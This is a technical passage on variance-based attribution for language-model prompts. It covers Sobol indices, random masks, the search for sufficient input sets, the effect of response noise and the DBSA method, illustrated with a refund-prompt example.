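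Liu and colleagues save about half the computation in leave-one-out by storing the model's intermediate results for the opening text that two prompts share. Hybrid masks should benefit similarly, since C matches A up to sentence i. Liu and colleagues also save computation by scoring whole paragraphs first and then only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones. This risks missing a fact that appears in two paragraphs.

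### The Sobol attribution method

Fel and colleagues turned this design into an attribution method that scores each input part by its total index. They divided a picture into 121 regions and used N = 32, which takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs. Their masks come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than independent draws. Because a total index has no sign, they also tested a variant that gives it the sign of the part's leave-one-out effect.

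The method did well on images. Erasing its highest-scoring pixels first lowered the classifier's score slightly faster than erasing those ranked highest by RISE, which used 8,000 runs.

Leave-one-out did better on text. Fel and colleagues scored the words in 1,000 film-review sentences, deleted up to 20 words from each in order of score, and tracked a BERT classifier's performance. A lower number means the method was better at finding important words. Leave-one-out reached 0.531, the signed variant 0.598, plain total indices 0.662 and Integrated Gradients 0.689. They attribute the gap to their masks, which removed half the words on average. When they removed far fewer, their result improved to 0.527. The deletion test starts from the complete sentence, so it favours scores measured with only a few words removed.

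*Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that now makes the method available for language models. It can explain both classifications and generated text, by token, word or sentence. The default is 32 perturbations, according to the documentation page *Sobol Attribution*. That may be enough for a rough ranking, but with N = 32 a closed index near zero has a standard error of about 0.18, which is too large for the tests described here.

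### Regression on random masks

A regression takes less computation if the only question is whether one score per sentence is enough. Butler and colleagues fitted additive scores with the lasso, using up to 8 × n × log₂(n) random masks. This limit is a rule of thumb from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a signal with few components from few measurements. They then measured R² on 1,000 new masks. For 50 sentences, fitting takes up to about 2,260 runs, and testing brings the total to about 3,260.

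The test uses new masks because a regression with many scores can match chance patterns in the data it was fitted to. If the scores are accurate, the R² on new masks approaches the sum of the first-order indices, which is 0.73 for the refund prompt.

The same runs can test small claimed sets. Sorting the 2,260 masks by the states of sentences 12 and 31 gives four groups of about 565 each. The variance of the group averages, divided by the total variance, estimates the closed index. A claim about ten sentences would need 1,024 groups with about two masks each, so paired masks are better for larger sets.

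### Reading the results

| Result | Conclusion | Refund prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Closed index of the claimed set is below 0.9 | The claim leaves something out | 0.73 for sentences 12 and 31 |
| First-order indices sum to less than 0.9 | One score per sentence is not enough | 0.73 |
| Total index is well above the first-order index | The sentence interacts with others, so the explanation needs groups | 0.27 and 0.07 for each date |
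| The k largest total indices sum to less than 0.9 | No set of k sentences is enough | 0.80 for k = 1 |

The last row follows from the definitions, because every effect inside a set counts toward the total index of at least one member. If all 50 sentences had total indices of 0.02, no ten of them could explain more than 20% of the variance, so the behaviour could not be attributed to a short list of sentences.

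Estimates close to a threshold need more masks before they support any of these conclusions. It is also a warning sign if a sentence's estimated first-order index is larger than its estimated total index, because this is impossible for the true values. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) notes that the usual formulas can produce such estimates.

A sensible order is to test the claimed set first, then run the regression, and measure every sentence only if the claim fails or the additive fit is poor. If only a few sentences have total indices above zero, the tester can run every combination of them. For sentences 12, 31 and 44, eight runs with the other 47 sentences in place are enough to find the whole rule, which is that the model needs sentence 12 and at least one of the dates in sentences 31 and 44.

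### Looking for copies

Two simpler tests would not have revealed that the model doesn't need sentence 31, which the colleague's claim includes. The first removes sentences 12 and 31 from the full prompt, which changes the answer to "no". The second keeps both and tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each of the others, which leaves the answer at "yes" every time. If 59 such masks in a row give "yes", the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of them would change the answer. The claimed set passes both tests, but removing each claimed sentence alone reveals the problem, because the answer is still "yes" without sentence 31.

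*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) describes a systematic search for alternative parts of the input that would each be enough for the model's decision. The algorithm repeatedly removes the part whose loss lowers the model's score least, until nothing is left. It then restores parts in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the score is high enough again. The restored parts form a sufficient set. The algorithm removes this set from the original input and repeats the search on the rest, stopping when what is left no longer supports the decision. In one beer review, it found three separate passages that were each enough for a model to predict a positive rating for aroma.

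For the refund prompt, the first search takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 runs and finds sentence 12 with one of the dates. The algorithm then removes both. The other date is useless without sentence 12, so the algorithm finds no second set. It can find only alternatives that share no parts. To find overlapping ones, the tester should remove one member of the first set at a time and search again each time.

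### Changing the removal method

Repeating the paired test takes only 512 runs, so it is practical to try another way of removing sentences, such as replacing them with a neutral placeholder instead of deleting them. For the refund claim, if the estimates from two removal methods differ by more than about 0.12, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the result then depends on the removal method as well as the model.

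Carter and colleagues found that replacing missing values with their average changed their models' predictions about as much as drawing replacements at random from other inputs. Replacing missing values with zeros changed the predictions more.

A test that replaces content may need more than one replacement. *Less Is Harder Than More* (2026) uses the example of a rule that gives the same result for counts of one and three but a different result for two. Changing "three" to "one" has no effect, so a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the count doesn't matter.

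### When responses are random

So far we have assumed that the same mask always gives the same output. That is essentially true when v is the log-probability of a fixed response. If the model writes a new response for each mask, some of the variance is due to chance, and no sentence in the input can explain that part.

Suppose the model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when the conditions for a refund hold and 0.1 when they don't. If the variance of single answers is 0.24, then 0.15 of it comes from the masks and 0.09 from chance, so the noise share is 0.09/0.24 = 0.375. Running each mask twice gives an estimate of this share, because the correlation between the two outputs is 1 minus the noise share, or 0.625 here. No explanation based on the prompt can have an R² above 0.625 for single answers.

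Noise lowers closed and first-order indices but raises total indices, as Kotlyarov and Prikhodko (2018) explain in *Calibration of Sobol indices estimates in case of noisy output*. Each of the 47 irrelevant sentences now seems to have a total index of 0.375, because the outputs of A and C can differ by chance. The mean dimension, which is the sum of the total indices, appears to be 19.6 instead of 1.33. Someone who ignored the noise would conclude that the whole prompt mattered. The correction is

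first-order index = measured index / (1 − noise share)

total index = (measured index − noise share) / (1 − noise share)

The first formula also works for closed indices, and converts the measured 0.46 for the colleague's claim back to 0.73. Kotlyarov and Prikhodko assume that the noise does not depend on the input, which is rarely true of yes/no answers. The formulas hold without that assumption if every run is independent and the aim is to explain the model's average output for each mask. The correction magnifies sampling errors, by a factor of at least 1.6 in this example.

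*Global sensitivity analysis and Wasserstein spaces* (2020) describes one convention that keeps the noise in the total variance and another that averages it out first. Anyone reporting a result should say which convention they used, since the same claim gives 0.46 under one and 0.73 under the other.

Naudot and colleagues store one response per mask and reuse it when computing Shapley values. This makes the outputs repeatable but doesn't remove the noise. Each stored response is still one random sample, and in the analysis the random differences between responses look like interactions among many sentences.

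### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, a method for models whose responses vary randomly. The method replaces one token at a time with tokens of similar meaning, chosen because they are its nearest neighbours in an embedding space. The model answers the original prompt and each changed prompt many times. The method then converts the responses to embeddings and tests whether responses to different prompts are less alike than responses to the same prompt. This gives an effect size and a p-value for each token, averaged over its neighbours.

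Rauba and colleagues' method needs no access to the model's internals or token probabilities, and it ignores changes in wording that don't affect the meaning. But it changes one token at a time, so it can miss information that appears more than once in the input, and it doesn't measure interactions between tokens. They leave a variance decomposition, which could measure those interactions, to future work. The method can also require many responses. Testing 750 tokens, with three neighbours each and 20 responses per prompt, would take 45,020 responses, including 20 to the original prompt.

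The published results are mainly illustrations. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect. Rankings of words agreed poorly across seven models, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.44. Rauba and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the models, but if most effects are no larger than the noise, even similar models would rank the words differently. Testing many tokens also produces false positives. Among 750 tokens with no effect, about 37 would appear significant by chance in a valid test at the 5% level.

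### What the tests can miss

Random masks rarely include any particular large combination of sentences. Suppose the model behaves differently only when ten specific sentences are all present. If each sentence is kept with probability 0.5, a mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of including all ten, so a test with 512 independent masks would miss the behaviour 61% of the time. Even if one or two masks included all ten, the closed index would hardly change. Keeping each sentence with probability 0.9 raises the chance of including all ten to 35%, so the test is worth repeating at a higher rate, especially if the rare behaviour would be dangerous.

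The tests also don't measure the refund policy's effect, because the policy stays fixed throughout. Nor can they show which of the two dates the model used when it had both. They cover only one prompt, so the tester would have to repeat the analysis on other customers' complaints before claiming that the model generally relies on purchase dates.
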